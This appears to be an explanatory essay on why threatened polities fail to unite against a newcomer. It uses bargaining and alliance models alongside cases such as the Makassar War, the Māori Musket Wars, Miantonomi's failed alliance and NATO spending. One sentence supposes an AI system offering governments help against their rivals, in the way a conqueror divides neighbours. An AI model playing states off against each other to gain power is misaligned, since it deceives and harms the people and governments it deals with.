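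Dividing the same claim among more people makes it cheaper to settle. By Che and Spier's formula, the defendant pays a total of $2 to settle with one plaintiff, $1 with two, 67 cents with three and about 38 cents with a very large number. If conquest works in a similar way, a newcomer can buy off a region of many small polities for less than a region of two large ones with the same total wealth and soldiers.

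Plaintiffs do no better when they name their own settlement prices. If none can afford to sue alone, the defendant can settle with all but one and ignore the last. Each plaintiff lowers its demand to avoid being left out, until they are all asking for nothing. Envoys who hurry to offer a newcomer their services can weaken each other's bargaining position in the same way.

Che and Spier suggest that the plaintiffs could protect themselves by agreeing to decide by unanimous vote, refuse unequal offers, or pay each other to hold out. Polities would find all of these harder because they have no court to enforce the agreement. A ban on unequal offers also fails if the newcomer approaches the polities in turn, since it can still improve its offer to the second after the first refuses. Paying each other is more promising. In the worked example, B could match the newcomer's 11 by giving A just over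 1, and B would still have almost 9. The Mexica tried something similar when they offered Tlaxcala salt, cloth and gold. But A might take B's gift and still accept the newcomer's offer.

The outcome also depends on what the neighbours know. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, show that the tactic can't succeed in equilibrium if offers are secret and a surprising offer doesn't change the recipient's beliefs about what the others were offered. B accepts 4 because it knows that A has already sided with the newcomer. Rasmusen and colleagues add that exclusion is unlikely if the customers can easily talk to each other. Talking should help against the lowest offers, because both neighbours would rather have 10 than 4. It helps less against an offer of 11, which A prefers to 10. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, an experiment on the same problem,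 found that communication reduced exclusion when the seller had to make equal offers, but that unequal offers made exclusion more likely among buyers who could communicate.

The theory shows what could happen, but not how often it happens. In *Naked Exclusion* (2000), a reply to other economists, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley conceded that the theory did not fit the US Supreme Court's leading cases on exclusive contracts and still needed testing.

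### Will the newcomer pay?

In most of the models, everyone receives what they agreed to. This is much less certain in a conquest. Once A has stood aside and B has submitted, A is alone too. The newcomer no longer needs A, so A loses its bargaining power and the newcomer can give it 4 instead of the promised 11.

If A thinks the newcomer will keep its word with probability *t*, the deal is worth 4 + 7*t* to A. A polity with a reliable ally should refuse unless *t* is above 6/7, or about 86%. A bigger promise is more attractive, but it also gives the newcomer more to gain by breaking it.

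However, this protects only neighbours who trust each other. If A is sure that B will sell, A can get no more than 4 by refusing, so even a small chance of receiving 11 is worth taking. Two polities can therefore accept promises that neither really believes.

A cautious polity can ask for payment in advance, keep its own army, or provide something the newcomer will still need after the war. Governments would have similar reasons to be cautious if an AI system offered to help them against their rivals.

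### Arung Palakka and the Dutch

In the Makassar War of 1666–1669, the newcomer, the Dutch East India Company, did reward its favoured ally. The Company was a trading company with the power to make war, and it fought Gowa, a kingdom in the south of Sulawesi, in what is now Indonesia. The Company wanted the spice trade to itself, but Gowa's port, Makassar, traded with all nations.

Most of the local divisions were older than the war. *The Heritage of Arung Palakka* (Andaya 1981) describes how Gowa defeated the neighbouring kingdom of Bone in 1644, reduced it from a vassal to a "slave" and took its nobles into exile. In 1660 Gowa summoned 10,000 Bugis (the people of Bone and several nearby kingdoms) to dig a canal that would cut off a fort the Dutch had captured, but they fled home instead. Their leaders included Arung Palakka, a young nobleman who had grown up at Gowa's court, and Gowa's own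 regent in Bone, whom the sultan had told that February to watch for any Dutch attempt to unite with the Bugis.

Gowa put down the revolt that followed, and Arung Palakka went into exile. He swore not to cut his hair until he had freed his people. When the Company sent a fleet against Gowa in November 1666, he sailed with it. The fleet carried about 1,860 people, fewer than 600 of them Dutch soldiers. His return set off an uprising in Bone and Soppeng, another Bugis kingdom, which gave the Company an army it could not have brought by sea.

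The Bugis states of Wajo and Luwu fought for Gowa, while Turatea, an area whose people were ethnically Makassar like Gowa's, came over to Arung Palakka. A treaty in November 1667 failed to end the war, which went on until Gowa's royal citadel fell in June 1669.

The Company kept a fort in Makassar, closed the port to other European traders and took over Gowa's dependencies. Arung Palakka became king of Bone in 1672 and dominated South Sulawesi's internal affairs until he died in 1696, while the Company controlled its foreign relations.

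The Company kept its side of the bargain with Arung Palakka for some 27 years after the victory, probably because it still needed him. It cared much more about trade than about governing the interior, and Andaya says it often confined itself to settling local disputes. Refugees from Sulawesi, many of them experienced fighters, remained a threat until their defeat on Java in 1679. Arung Palakka also had his own army, so the Company could not easily have cheated him.

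Bone was also easier to win over than A in the worked example. A victory for Gowa would have left Bone in servitude, so Bone had far less than A's 10 to lose by deserting the common defence. The Company had worried that Gowa would ally with the powerful Javanese states of Banten and Mataram, but revolts in Bone and Mandar in 1659 reassured it that Gowa would be too busy at home.

Competition for Dutch favour continued after the war. No local prince could rule confidently without the Company's approval. Arung Palakka kept reminding people that he had it, and he came to suspect any other ruler who seemed to have it too. He ordered the killing of Arung Bakke Todani, once one of his staunchest supporters. Arung Palakka's rule was so complete that the customary forms of protest stopped working, which contributed to a large emigration.

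Later rulers of Bone had no permanent guarantee of Dutch favour. Arung Palakka's family ruled the main kingdoms of South Sulawesi into the twentieth century, but the Dutch colonial government fought Bone in 1824–1825 and again in 1859–1860.

### Muskets in New Zealand

Māori lived in many independent groups, some of which had long-standing grievances against others. In about 1807, Ngāpuhi, a group from the far north, took a few muskets into battle against Ngāti Whātua and lost, because the slow-loading guns could not stop an ambush at close quarters. Hongi Hika, who survived the defeat and later led Ngāpuhi, seems to have decided that they needed many more guns. He visited England in 1820 and came home through Sydney the next year with several hundred muskets. He then led large expeditions against groups further south that had few or none.

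Those groups now urgently needed guns of their own. They traded pigs, potatoes and dressed flax to visiting ships, and by some accounts gave about a ton of flax for a musket. Guns helped a group take captives, who did some of the work of producing these goods and so helped it get more guns.

Most of the fighting in the Musket Wars took place between about 1818 and the mid-1830s. A common estimate is that 20,000 people died, out of a population of perhaps 100,000. Nobody counted the dead, and other estimates differ widely. Many survivors lost their land or their freedom.

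This required no European plan to divide Māori, because ordinary trade was enough to create a prisoner's dilemma. The traders competed with each other and sold to anyone who could pay. The Church Missionary Society, a British Protestant mission, told its missionaries not to deal in muskets, but some did because it was hard to buy food with anything else. A group with muskets could attack a neighbour that had none, and a group without them risked destruction. Each group was therefore better off buying muskets, whatever the others did, even though they would all have been safer if nobody had bought them.

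The buyers also had less reason than Arung Palakka to worry about broken promises, because they could inspect a musket, hand over the flax and take the gun home the same day. As more groups obtained muskets, the early buyers lost their advantage, which is one reason the fighting declined. The wars probably had other causes too. Potatoes, which Europeans had also introduced, made it easier to feed long expeditions, and Māori groups had fought each other long before muskets or potatoes arrived.

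### Joining for safety and joining for gain

Schweller's main objection to Walt was that states often bandwagon for profit, even when no threat forces them to. In the worked example, A joins for gain, while B submits for safety because it would otherwise have to fight alone.

An ally who wants to stop A and B from leaving needs to be able to tell them apart. As in the stag hunt, assurance of help might be enough to keep B. To keep A, someone would have to offer it more than the newcomer does, punish it for leaving, or persuade it that the newcomer will not keep its promises.

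Wajo seems to have sided with Gowa before the Makassar War at least partly for gain. It helped Gowa defeat Bone in 1643. When the victors divided the Bone prisoners after the second war in 1644, Wajo refused its share, saying that Bone and Wajo were one land. But Andaya notes that Wajo still took the opportunity to recover from Bone several areas it regarded as its own. It may also have been afraid to refuse Gowa's call for troops.

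Arung Palakka is harder to classify. By Walt's standard he was balancing when he joined the Company, because Gowa was a much nearer danger to Bone than the Dutch were. Yet he went on to rule far more of Sulawesi than he needed to keep Bone free. Most Māori who bought muskets wanted protection from each other or victory over each other. They were not bandwagoning, because they did not need to take the Europeans' side to get either.

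## Why did those who wished to resist leave it to others or distrust one another?

A polity could refuse the newcomer's gifts, have no serious quarrel with its neighbours and want them to win, yet still keep its army at home. Sometimes it expected its neighbours to win without its help. At other times it was willing to fight, but doubted that its neighbours would, or feared what they might do after the victory.

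### Why the largest ally pays most

Leaving the fight to others is most tempting when their defence also protects those who stay at home. Economists call something a public good if people who haven't paid for it can't be stopped from benefiting, or if one more person can benefit at little or no extra cost. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated common defence as a public good shared by allies to explain why NATO's smaller members spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the larger ones did.

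An example with invented numbers illustrates their argument. Two allies face the same newcomer. Their total defence, *G*, is worth 2*v*√*G* to each of them, where *v* depends on how much that ally has to protect, and each unit costs its supplier 1. The next unit is worth *v*/√*G* to an ally, so it stops adding units when *G* reaches *v*², where the next unit is worth only what it costs. The larger ally, with a *v* of 6, wants a total of 36, and the smaller ally, with a *v* of 3, wants 9.

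Suppose each ally starts by supplying the amount it would want on its own, for a total of 45 units. Another unit is then worth only about 0.89 to the larger ally, less than its cost of 1, so the larger ally cuts back until the total is 36. The smaller ally values the last of those units at only 0.5, so it cuts back too, and the larger ally makes up the difference. This continues until the larger ally supplies all 36 units and the smaller supplies none. But every unit benefits both allies. When the total is *G*, the next unit is worth 9/√*G* to the pair, which equals its cost at 81 units, so that is the best total for them jointly.

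| Arrangement | Total defence | Benefit minus cost, larger ally | Benefit minus cost, smaller ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 36 and 9, separately | 36 | 9 |
| Alliance, each suits itself | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Best joint level, larger pays 66 and smaller 15 | 81 | 42 | 39 |
| Best joint level, each pays in proportion to its benefit | 81 | 54 | 27 |

The alliance makes the smaller polity four times better off and does nothing for the larger one. The smaller ally would refuse to pay in proportion to its benefit, however fair that sounds, because it gets 36 by paying nothing and only 27 by paying its share. It would pay at most 18. Even if the larger ally agreed to pay 66 and the smaller 15, each would be tempted to cheat, since the last unit costs 1 and is worth only two thirds to the larger ally and one third to the smaller. More allies make the shortfall worse. Ten polities with a *v*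 of 6 would still supply only 36 between them, though 3,600 would be best for the group.

NATO members' defence budgets for 1964 fit the theory fairly well. The United States, by far the largest member, spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, while Denmark spent 3.3% and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. Across the 14 members in Olson and Zeckhauser's data, the rankings by national product and by share spent on defence have a correlation of about 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Portugal was the largest exception. It ranked thirteenth in national product but second in the share it spent on defence, probably because it was fighting to keep its African colonies.

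Olson and Zeckhauser also allow that in all-out war, or at times of exceptional insecurity, a state may not reduce its own effort at all when its allies do more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American support grew. Poland may be a more recent case. According to *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, a commentary from IGCC, a University of California institute, Poland raised its military budget by 60% after Russia invaded Ukraine, although President Biden had pledged to defend all NATO territory. The commentary treats this as a sign that the pledge did not reassure Poland, but fear of Russia could have led Poland to spend more even if its government trusted Biden completely.

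A polity with an invading army at its border was in a similar position. Free-riding therefore better explains why polities prepare poorly in the years before a threat arrives than why they refuse to fight once it has. Free-riding also depends on geography, because a fort that blocks a mountain pass protects everyone behind it, while a city wall protects only the city.

### Passing the buck

Buck-passing is a diplomatic form of free-riding in which a state that wants an aggressor stopped tries to leave the job to another state. Unlike a state that bandwagons, a buck-passer hopes the aggressor will lose.

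Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, contrast this with the opposite error, chain-ganging, in which allies bind themselves so tightly that one can drag the rest into a war. They argue that which error Europe's powers made depended on whether their leaders thought attackers or defenders had the advantage. Before 1914 leaders expected attackers to win quickly, so they did not dare let an ally fall. Before the Second World War they had more faith in defence, and each could hope that someone else would wear Germany down.

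Suppose a bystander loses 3 by joining the war but is then safe. If it stays out, it loses nothing if its neighbour holds, but 10 if the neighbour falls and the aggressor moves on. The bystander will stay out if it thinks the neighbour has more than a 70% chance of holding alone. A government that puts the chance at 80% when it is really 40% will leave its neighbour to fight alone without any ill will, and it will lose an average of 6 to avoid losing 3.

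The Soviet leader Joseph Stalin seems to have made this kind of error. His pact with Germany in August 1939 left France and Britain to fight Germany, and another war like the First World War would have kept all three busy for years. Instead France fell in about six weeks in 1940, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union a year later. The pact also let Stalin take eastern Poland and the Baltic states, though, so he wasn't only leaving the fighting to others.

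Where leaders expect attackers to win quickly, the threatened neighbours' situation is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, so distrust is a greater danger than leaving resistance to others.

### Ten willing polities

Distrust becomes more damaging as the number of allies grows. In the stag hunt with two polities, each needed at least a 50% chance that the other would fight. Suppose that ten polities must all fight to win, with the same payoffs, and that each is 90% likely to fight. The chance that the other nine will all fight is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so each polity does better to submit. At 90%, seven polities would still fight, because the chance that the other six all fight is 0.53, but eight would not, because the chance that the other seven all fight is 0.48. For ten to fight, each has to be about 93% sure of every other.

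Their real position is worse. If the polities can all do this calculation, each knows that the others have good reason to submit, so the 90% estimate was too high. Ten governments that all want to fight can end up submitting even if none of them is cowardly or treacherous.

The calculation assumes that the polities decide independently and that the coalition needs every one of them. If they can watch each other's armies gather, each arrival makes the next more likely. A coalition with strength to spare is also much less fragile. If any eight of the ten are enough, a polity that fights has about a 95% chance of being on the winning side. This reduces distrust, but it again tempts each polity to stay at home, because there is a 77% chance that at least eight of the other nine will come and win without it.

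### What the ally will do afterwards

A polity may be certain that its ally will fight and still have reason to hold back, because the ally could turn on it after they win. In the stag hunt, joint victory was worth 4 and submission 2. Let *r* be the chance that the ally betrays the polity after the victory and leaves it with 0. Joint victory is then worth 4(1 − *r*), and the polity does better to submit to the newcomer if *r* is above 50%. If it is only 80% sure that the ally will fight, it does better to submit if *r* is above 37.5%.

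The ally can't simply promise to behave. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that two states may go to war even when both prefer a peaceful bargain, because one of them will later be strong enough to break it. In 2006 Robert Powell traced several apparently different causes of war to this commitment problem, especially to large, rapid shifts in power.

Fearon and Powell's explanation of wars between enemies can also apply to allies, because victory over a common threat can suddenly shift power between them. One ally may end up with most of the captured land and weapons, and neither still needs the other's army. A ruler can sincerely promise during the war to respect a partner's borders, then find a year after it ends that breaking the promise is safe and profitable. The partner can foresee this at the start, as Maxixcatzin did when the Mexica made their offer in 1520. Allies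 of similar strength who divide the gains evenly have less to fear, but a small polity can rarely choose the size of its neighbours.

Forming an alliance can also provoke the newcomer before the alliance has achieved anything. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why new alliances so rarely lead to preventive war, meaning an attack to stop an opponent from becoming stronger. In their theory, prospective allies can avoid provoking the common enemy by offering it concessions, but this works only if the alliance is limited in power or slow to take effect. An alliance weak enough for the newcomer to tolerate may be too weak to stop it, and threatened neighbours who want a strong one have reason to prepare it in secret.

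### Miantonomi's appeal

Miantonomi, a sachem, or leader, of the Narragansetts in what is now Rhode Island, found that secrecy has its own dangers. In 1637 his people and the Mohegans, led by their sachem Uncas, helped the English colonists defeat the Pequots, the Narragansetts' rivals to the west. The English burned the Pequot settlement at Mystic with hundreds of people inside. The 1638 Treaty of Hartford gave the Narragansetts and Mohegans many of the surviving Pequots, but the English took the Pequots' land. *Excerpt from speech made by Narragansett sachem Miantonomi*, from the Plimoth Patuxet museum in Massachusetts, suggests that the war and its aftermath drove him to seek an alliance against the English.

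In about 1642 he took his proposal to the Montauketts of eastern Long Island, whose sachem was Wyandanch. The fullest account is *So Must We Be One..., Otherwise We Shall Be All Gone Shortly*, an extract from a 1660 narrative by Lion Gardener. Gardener was an English military engineer who had bought an island from Wyandanch and was friendly with him.

On the earlier of at least two visits, Miantonomi urged Wyandanch to stop giving the English wampum, shell beads used in the region for tribute and trade. He said that the English were not sachems and that their one ruler across the sea would not even thank Wyandanch for it. Wyandanch feared that the English would kill his people as they had killed the Pequots. The Narragansetts replied that the Pequots had killed an Englishman and the Montauketts had not. When Wyandanch asked Gardener what to say, Gardener told him to put the visitors off for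 a month and consult John Haynes, a leader of the Connecticut colony. Haynes forbade Wyandanch to give the Narragansetts anything.

Miantonomi came back with a troop of men while Wyandanch was away. The Narragansetts usually received presents on such journeys, but this time he gave presents instead, and he called the Montaukett elders brothers. He said the English called each other brother, and "so must we be one as they are", or they would all soon be gone. In their fathers' time, he said, the woods had been full of deer and turkeys and the coves full of fish. Now English cattle ate the grass, English pigs spoiled the clam banks, and everyone would starve.

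He then proposed that in forty days, on a clear night, three fires would give the signal, and the next day every people in the alliance would attack the colonists at the same time. They would kill men, women and children, but spare the cows for food until the deer recovered. He said that all the sachems from east to west had agreed, including the Mohawks, and the elders approved the plan.

When Wyandanch came home, the elders told him nothing for three days. He went to Gardener, who suggested a way to find out what the elders had discussed. Gardener then sent the details to the leaders of Connecticut and New Haven, but his boat was away, so the letters took fifteen days to arrive. The elders realised what had happened and sent a canoe across by moonlight to warn the Narragansetts, and the plan collapsed.

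When Massachusetts summoned Miantonomi to Boston, he denied the charge and blamed Uncas for it. In 1643 he attacked Uncas with nearly 1,000 men and lost to a force about half that size. John Winthrop, the governor of Massachusetts, wrote in his journal that Miantonomi's armour slowed his flight, and that two of Miantonomi's own captains seized him and handed him over to Uncas, hoping to save themselves. Uncas killed the captains at once.

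Uncas then asked the English what to do with his prisoner. The commissioners of the United Colonies, a defensive union that Massachusetts, Plymouth, Connecticut and New Haven had formed earlier that year, made the decision. They concluded that Uncas would not be safe while Miantonomi lived, and they let Uncas put him to death with English witnesses present. Uncas's brother killed Miantonomi with a hatchet. Plimoth Patuxet dates the execution to 1641, but the union did not yet exist then.

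Gardener's version of the speech may be unreliable. He wrote it down again almost twenty years later, and he had heard it from Wyandanch, who was not there and had to get it out of his own elders. Both men gained from exposing a dangerous plot. Miantonomi's claim that everyone else had already joined is also doubtful, because he had good reason to make it whether or not it was true.

### Selling a proposal to unite

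Wyandanch had good reasons to report the plan. The Narragansetts were his rivals and were used to receiving presents from his people, so a victory might only have restored their dominance. Miantonomi had also helped the English against another native people only five years earlier. The English could offer Wyandanch immediate protection from the Narragansetts. Their support later helped make him the leading sachem on Long Island, though raiders from the mainland still carried off his daughter in the 1650s.

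In the simple stag hunt, a polity that decides not to fight gains nothing by harming the one that does. This changes when a newcomer rewards informers. If reporting the plan is worth 3 for certain and a joint victory is worth 4, keeping quiet is better only for a leader who is more than 75% sure of that victory. If someone does report the plan, whoever proposed it may lose much more than an ally who turned up to fight and found no one else there, because the newcomer knows exactly whom to remove.

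Informers also make talking less effective as a remedy. In the stag hunt, an ally's promise to fight was believable because nobody gained by making it falsely, but an informer gains by agreeing to everything, learning the date and selling it. The planner still has to talk, since many polities will come only if they have heard that others will, but each leader he approaches adds to the risk of discovery. If he approaches ten leaders and each is 95% likely to keep the secret, the chance that none of them tells is about 60%. With twenty leaders it is about 36%.

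Wyandanch once told Gardener that, because the Narragansetts' plots always came out, they would leave the English alone until they had destroyed Uncas and Wyandanch himself. Then they and their allies would turn on the colonists. If he was right, the fear of informers gave the Narragansetts a reason to fight other native peoples first, as Miantonomi did in 1643.

### How often do allies keep their word?

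Written treaties between modern states provide better evidence of how far allies can rely on each other. Counts from the 1980s suggested that allies joined a war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found it hard to see why leaders would make alliances if that were true, so they looked at what each treaty required. Many treaties applied only to particular enemies or regions, and many did not oblige anyone to fight. They found that states did what they had promised 74.5% of the time.

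Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) took the same approach but added the years 1945 to 2003, and found a rate of only 50%. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, examines why the results were so low. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025) gives the newest estimate.

| Estimate | Period | Alliances included | Share honoured |
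|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | defence, offence and non-aggression pacts | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | all types | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | defence pacts | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | defence pacts | 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues | about 200 years | alliances that a war brought into effect | about two thirds |

Most of the gap comes from the years after 1945. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, Storm counts 59 occasions before 1945 when a war tested an alliance, and 43 from 1945 on. Their percentages for defence pacts correspond to 42 promises kept out of 102, with only six of those 42 in the later period. States therefore kept 36 of 59 promises, or 61%, in the earlier period. Part of the remaining difference from 74.5% may come from non-aggression pacts, which are easier to keep because they only require a state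 not to attack its partner.

The post-war figure of 14% is probably too low. The data count each alliance that a war activates as a separate case, so the Six-Day War of 1967 appears six times. The Arab League appears seven times across different wars, always as a failure. Chiba and colleagues also find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, but they attribute the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

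Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's definition of help is strict as well. A state counts as taking part in a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people in battle. In 1958 China fired almost 475,000 shells at islands that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast. The United States, Taiwan's ally, escorted Taiwanese supply ships and sent artillery and air-to-air missiles, which helped Taiwan win in the air. Taiwan kept the islands, but the case counts as a broken promise. Other entries are harder to excuse, such as the Soviet Union's defence pact with Hungary, which the Soviet Union invaded in 1956.

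Wars are also a biased test of alliances, because those that deter attackers are never tested and those that look unreliable are more likely to be attacked. Storm calculates that wars tested 53% of the alliances active before 1945, but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. NATO is not among the post-war cases, because the data leave out attacks by non-state groups and its members have invoked their promise of mutual defence only once, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

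Even the more hopeful rates are too low to hold a large coalition together. If each ally keeps its promise 74.5% of the time, a polity that needs two allies has a 56% chance that both will come, which is just enough in the stag hunt. If it needs three, the chance falls to 41%, which is too low. At a rate of two thirds, the chance is too low even with two allies. Most of the polities that faced Cortés or the English had no long record of kept treaties with each other, so they probably had less reason for confidence than these figures suggest. Reliability also varies with circumstances. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), a later study by Leeds, links violations to changes in a state's power or its way of making policy since it signed the treaty.

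Allies can lose trust in one another even when none has broken a promise in war. Haynes (2026), in *Retrenchment Signaling and the Erosion of NATO Credibility under Trump 2.0*, followed opinion for a year in five NATO countries and Russia, and in the British and German parliaments. Belief in the American commitment to defend NATO fell sharply during the first year of President Trump's second term. Belief in the other allies rose, but by less, so the alliance as a whole lost credibility. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory implies a similar shortfall in forces. In the example with two allies, if the larger one withdraws its 36 units, the smaller raises its own defence from nothing to 9.

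## How could a polity tell whether it would be attacked next?

A polity can trust its neighbours and be ready to fight beside them, yet stay out of a war because it doesn't expect to be attacked itself. An aggressor that attacks next door may want the whole region, or it may want one disputed port. Che and colleagues built their model around this uncertainty. In the model, two polities would always unite if they knew the aggressor was coming for both of them, so they fail to unite only because they are unsure of its aims.

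### The bystander's rule

Conquering the first polity is worth *b*₁ to the aggressor and conquering the second is worth *b*₂, both between 0 and 1. Only the aggressor knows the values, but everyone knows that *b*₁ is at least as large as *b*₂, perhaps because the first polity is closer or holds a disputed province. Any attack therefore starts with the first polity, and the second becomes the bystander.

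If the aggressor attacks, the first polity surrenders or fights. If it fights, the bystander sees this and decides whether to join. Unless the two have fought together, the aggressor then chooses whether to attack the bystander. The other quantities are common knowledge, and the table gives their values in the paper's example, with the loss from conquest set at 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
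| *c* | cost to the aggressor of each attack, including damage to its reputation | varies |
| *ℓ* | a polity's loss if the aggressor conquers it | 1 |
| *d* | a polity's loss from fighting, whatever the result | 0.4 |
| *p*₁ | chance that the aggressor beats a polity fighting alone | 0.8 |
| *p*₂ | chance that the aggressor beats both polities fighting together | 0.2 |
| *φ* | chance that the bystander is next, given the first attack | depends on *c* |
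| *κ* | highest *φ* at which the bystander stays out | 0.6 |

A polity that surrenders loses 1. A polity that fights loses an average of 1.2 if it fights alone and 0.6 if another joins it. A bystander that knew it would be attacked next would join, and the first polity would fight rather than surrender because it would know that help was coming.

If a bystander doesn't know whether the aggressor will come back for it, its expected loss from joining is *p*₂*ℓ* + *d*. Its expected loss from staying out is *φℓ*, where *φ* is the chance that the aggressor comes back and the bystander has to surrender alone. It stays out if *φ* is at most *κ* = *p*₂ + *d*/*ℓ*, which is 0.6 here, so it can reasonably stay out even when it thinks it is more likely than not to be next. The first polity foresees that the bystander will stay out, so it surrenders.

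### Why a costlier attack can look less alarming

The bystander has to infer *φ* from the first attack. If the first polity is going to surrender, the aggressor attacks it whenever *b*₁ is at least *c*, and then attacks the bystander if *b*₂ is also at least *c*. So *φ* is the chance that the second attack is worthwhile, given that the first one was.

In the example, two values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the larger belongs to the first polity. Both values reach *c* with probability (1 − *c*)², and at least one does with probability 1 − *c*². Dividing the first probability by the second gives *φ*(*c*) = (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*), which falls as the cost rises.

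| Attack cost | *φ* | Bystander | Chance of a first attack | Chance that the bystander has to fight or surrender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | joins | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | joins | 0 | 0 |
| just above 0.25 | just under 0.60 | can stay out | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | can stay out | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | can stay out | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When each attack costs 0.2, nobody attacks. The aggressor would have to fight both polities and would win only a fifth of the time. Even if each polity were worth the maximum of 1, the aggressor's average gain would be 0.4, which only equals the cost of two attacks. When the cost rises to 0.25, the bystander can stay out, the first polity surrenders, and every aggressor that values the first polity at 0.25 or more attacks it. The probability of an attack rises from 0 to 0.94. This small increase in cost makes both polities much less safe,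 and the cost would have to reach about 0.71 before attacks were as rare as they were at 0.1.

This happens because most reasons for attacking aren't strong enough when the aggressor would lose a lot by it. An aggressor that would lose little needs little reason to take one neighbour and probably has enough reason to take the next. But when conquest is shocking, a bystander can suppose that only an unusual grievance could have made it worthwhile. Che and colleagues mention Germany's remilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1936 and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, both of which the aggressor presented as special cases.

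The argument depends on everyone knowing *c*. Neighbours often don't know how much an aggressor minds being condemned, so a shocking attack is evidence that it minds very little, which should frighten them more. The result is therefore more convincing for costs that outsiders can estimate, such as likely casualties, than for the moral and diplomatic costs the paper applies it to.

### One attack, two readings

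The jump to 0.94 also assumes that the neighbours divide whenever division is possible, but they don't have to. From 0.25 upwards, the example has two stable outcomes, and each comes about if everyone expects it. If everyone expects the first polity to surrender, aggressors with modest aims attack too, so an attack is only mildly alarming and the bystander stays out. If everyone expects joint resistance, only an aggressor that badly wanted both polities would consider attacking, so the bystander would find any attack alarming and join the defence.

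The neighbours could thus move from surrender to resistance without any more soldiers, if they came to expect resistance from each other. There is also an outcome in between, in which the aggressor can't be sure whether it will meet joint resistance. At a cost of 0.3, it then attacks with probability 0.80 and meets joint resistance about 20% of the time. Che and colleagues suggest that this may have happened to Russia in 2022, when it perhaps expected other countries to treat Ukraine as a separate dispute. This reading is plausible, but the model allows for division, resistance and a mixture of the two, so it can fit almost any single war.

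### Linked fates, comfort and propaganda

An attack on one polity is strong evidence of danger to another if the aggressor's reasons for wanting the first also apply to the second. Aggressors benefit when their victims' fates seem unconnected. Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's communist leader, used the term "salami tactics" for removing his opponents one slice at a time, and each group could treat the attack on another as a separate quarrel.

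An aggressor's well-known claim on the first polity has a similar effect, because some aggressors that want only that polity will then attack it. At a cost of 0.24 and with no such claim, *φ* is 0.61 and the bystander joins. If everyone knows the first polity is worth an extra 0.1 to the aggressor, *φ* falls to 0.59 and the bystander can stay out.

Some bystanders also misjudge the danger because the truth is unpleasant. In the model, a polity prone to wishful thinking cares about how safe it feels as well as how safe it is, and can convince itself that *φ* is somewhat lower than it really is. If it gives the two concerns equal weight and can halve its estimate of the probability, it stays out until the true *φ* passes 0.8, while a clear-headed bystander would join at 0.6.

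Another mistake is to think that neutrality alone will earn the aggressor's goodwill. The Netherlands had been neutral for a century and had stayed out of the First World War, and Belgium adopted an independent foreign policy in 1936, hoping to avoid another war. Germany invaded both in May 1940. The Dutch, at least, had reason from experience to trust neutrality, so the paper's term for this mistake, "magical thinking", seems harsh in their case.

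Propaganda also affects this judgement. An aggressor can emphasise a grievance against its first victim, and the victim can reply that the attack is part of a larger plan. In 2023 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told European leaders that Russian weapons firing at Ukraine were already pointed at its neighbours. But the formal result applies only to true messages. It explains why a real grievance reassures bystanders, but not why a false one would. To explain why lies succeed, Che and colleagues appeal instead to bystanders' wishful thinking.

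### Treaties that divide and treaties that unite

A neutrality treaty between the aggressor and the bystander can make both the bystander and its neighbour less safe. Suppose the treaty adds 0.1 to the aggressor's cost of attacking the bystander and to the bystander's cost of helping its neighbour. At an attack cost of 0.2, the two polities would unite without the treaty, and the aggressor would attack neither. With the treaty, the bystander's chance of being attacked next falls from 0.67 to 0.51, while the chance above which it would help its neighbour rises from 0.6 to 0.7. It therefore stays out, and the chance of an attack on its neighbour rises from 0 to 0.96. The bystander's own overall chance of being attacked rises from 0 to 0.49.

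Poland signed an agreement of this sort in January 1934, when it and Germany promised not to use force against each other for ten years. When Germany took part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, Poland did not help the Czechs and seized a disputed district from them. The Poles and Czechs had quarrelled over that district since 1919, though, so Poland might have done the same without the agreement. Hitler was still praising the agreement in January 1939, but Germany renounced it that April and invaded Poland in September.

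A collective-defence treaty penalises a polity that abandons its ally. The penalty only has to make up the difference between *φ* and *κ*, so it can work even if the bystander isn't convinced that it is next. When *κ* is 0.3, a penalty worth just over 6% of the loss from conquest is enough, and the chance of an attack falls from 0.91 to 0. When *κ* is 0.5, the penalty has to be about 27% of that loss. The model assumes the penalty exists, but the record of broken alliances suggests that many governments have found it bearable.

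Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, found that states were less likely to start disputes with a target that had defensive allies, and more likely to when outside powers had promised the challenger to stay out. Both findings fit the model, but they also fit a simpler explanation, since a promise of neutrality removes a possible opponent whatever the bystander believes about its own danger. Other researchers argue that defensive alliances provoke conflict. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* re-analyses the data used by both groups of researchers and finds signs that alliances provoke conflict only when the challenger and target have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it otherwise.

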